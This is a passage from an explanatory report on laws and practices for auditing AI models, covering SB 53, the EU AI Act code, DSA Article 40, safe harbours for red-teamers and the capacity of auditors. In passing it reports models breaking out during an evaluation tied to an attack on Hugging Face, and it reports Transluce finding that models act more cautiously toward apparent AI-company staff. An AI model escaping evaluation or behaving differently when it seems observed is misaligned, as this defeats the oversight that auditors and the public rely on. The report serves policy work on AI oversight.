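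These are good terms for the evaluators a company chooses, but each company also sets the selection criteria. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused.

### SB 53 and the American bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and to state how much outside evaluators helped assess each new model. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the law.

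Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but the attack on Hugging Face didn't count as one. Goyal and colleagues explain that the law defines these incidents narrowly, around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The attack caused nothing on this scale, and the models broke out during an evaluation. OpenAI could therefore choose whether to invite outside investigators.

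Some bills would go further. An Illinois bill, HB 4705/SB 3261, would add checks on whether companies follow their own safety policies. It was still a proposal when the auditing organisation AVERI endorsed it in April 2026. In Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would require developers to give a government testing programme material such as weights and training data. In late November 2026, Goyal and colleagues still described federal audit requirements as proposals. Any federal bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

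Even when an audit is compulsory, the owner can still choose the auditor. New York City requires yearly bias audits of some hiring software, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly compliance audits of designated services, but in both cases the company hires the auditor. Hartmann and colleagues warn that auditors under contract may cater to their clients.

### Duties to keep what has been withdrawn

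None of the laws now in force appears to make an owner keep a dataset or model for auditors after withdrawing it. They require less than that:

| Rule | Who can inspect without the owner's consent | What the owner must keep |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 40 | Vetted researchers whose request a coordinator approves | Nothing specifically for researchers |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The Commission and experts it appoints | Under the code, a model's documentation for ten years after release |
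| SB 53 | No independent auditor | The full text of anything redacted from its published safety documents, for five years |

Under Article 40, a company can answer a request by showing that the data don't exist. The coordinator checks whether that is true and whether the lack of access is permanent, but the rules don't penalise a company for deleting the data before the request.

The bills wouldn't obviously close this gap. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill mainly covers models that developers want to deploy, not ones they have withdrawn. The Illinois bill would apparently help only if a company promised in its own safety policy to keep withdrawn models and an auditor checked whether it had.

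Courts can act without the owner's consent. In the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The newspaper's side also searched OpenAI's training data on computers the company provided. But only the people suing get this kind of access, and courts usually restrict what they can reveal.

Anthropic promised in 2025 to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public for as long as the company exists. That is more than any of these laws requires, but the promise gives outsiders no right to inspect the weights.

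An auditor investigating PaperTrail, the invented dataset of scanned documents, would get little help from any of this, because the university lab that deleted it isn't a designated service or a frontier AI developer. The deletion might have been encouraged by data protection law, which requires organisations to erase personal data that they no longer need. A law that required owners to keep sealed copies would need an exception for child sexual abuse material, and rules on who pays for storage and who may open the copies.

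### Auditors who come uninvited

Some outsiders test a model through an ordinary account without telling the company, and they may see things that an invited auditor would miss. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Transluce gave models identical tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The models' behavior differed little on average, but they tended to be more cautious with users who seemed to work at AI companies.

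Uninvited auditors take legal risks. Many companies' terms of service forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and a company can close the account of anyone who tries. NTIA warned in 2024 that researchers could also face claims for breach of contract or copyright. American computer-crime law punishes unauthorised access to computers, but in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people who are entitled to see information don't commit this crime merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. NTIA noted that the ruling had not fully dispelled researchers' fears.

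In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and not to suspend their accounts for that testing. They suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance, since a tester's prompts can look just like a criminal's. They also suggested that companies could explain their suspensions and hear appeals.

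*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for flaw reports and rules of conduct for the people who send them. Companies would accept reports on a wide range of flaws, not just security holes, and protect good-faith reporters from legal action. A shared system would pass each report to other developers who might be affected, because a trick that works on one model often works on others.

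Companies have adopted parts of this. Many already promise not to sue people who report security holes, but those promises may not cover someone who gets a chatbot to produce dangerous instructions. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. In April OpenAI launched a bounty for universal jailbreaks, but only of its biology safeguards. The EU code's promise against retaliation covers only evaluators the signatories selected.

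No leading developer appears to have promised full protection to everyone who tests its models in good faith. Even such a promise wouldn't cover every test, because a company can't waive criminal law, including the law on generating child abuse imagery.

From January 2027, European researchers will have a firmer right to examine ChatGPT, because OpenAI will have to let those who qualify under Article 40 collect its public data. But it isn't clear how much of ChatGPT counts as public, since most of its answers appear in private conversations.

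### Security and trade secrets

The most serious objection to compelled access is that it could let a spy or a careless researcher reach dangerous material. The DSA partly addresses this risk by letting a coordinator take extra time over an application that might threaten the EU's security and keep the data inside a secure environment. Weller noted that when platforms argued against Article 40 on the grounds that researchers would mishandle sensitive data, they were regularly selling such data.

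That reply doesn't work for the weights of a model that can break into computer networks, which a company wouldn't sell to anyone. The DSA's safeguards are also designed for information about users and services, and no requests had been approved by mid-September, so the safeguards were untested. A right to inspect dangerous models would be safer if it covered only a few cleared auditors working in the owner's secure rooms.

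Trade secrets are a weaker reason to refuse an audit. Under the 2025 rules, a company's commercial interests don't automatically justify refusing a request, but they can justify stricter conditions on researchers' access to the data. AI laws could use the same rule, so that a company keeps the protection it needs against competitors but can't use a trade secret to avoid the audit.

### Finding enough auditors

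A legal right to audit doesn't ensure that there are enough qualified auditors. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role in the development team. The EU code allows for a shortage by excusing companies that can't find a qualified evaluator, but this also gives them a reason not to search very hard.

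Narrower audits need fewer specialists. Checking whether PaperTrail's files appear in a company's training records takes someone who can compare hashes and someone who understands how the company stores its data. Under Article 40, the researchers also bring their own question and funding, so the regulator doesn't have to employ a team for every subject.

Cooperation is harder to compel than access to data. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," Chiodo said, and he thinks a million documents are no more use to an auditor than none. Article 40 entitles researchers to data and the documentation needed to understand them, but not to conversations with engineers. An unwilling company could therefore obey the law and still be little help, while a willing one can tell an auditor where to look.

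Auditors who get on well with a company's staff may find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called Amodei's plan to embed auditors among employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." An auditor with a legal right of access could still accept a company's help, and would be freer to publish an unwelcome finding because the company couldn't end that access.

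### When governments keep the findings

A government's right to inspect doesn't guarantee that the public will learn anything. California's public records law doesn't apply to incident reports made under SB 53, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. The AI Act requires the Commission to protect confidential information it obtains from companies. Outsiders may get only an official conclusion or nothing, as with the American nuclear agency's tests of Anthropic's models.

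Article 40 is better on this point because it requires vetted researchers to make their results public. The coordinator also has to publish a summary of every request it sends to a company, including the data requested and the conditions of access. The rules don't require it to publish refusals. The public learned why the TikTok application failed because the researchers chose to write about it.
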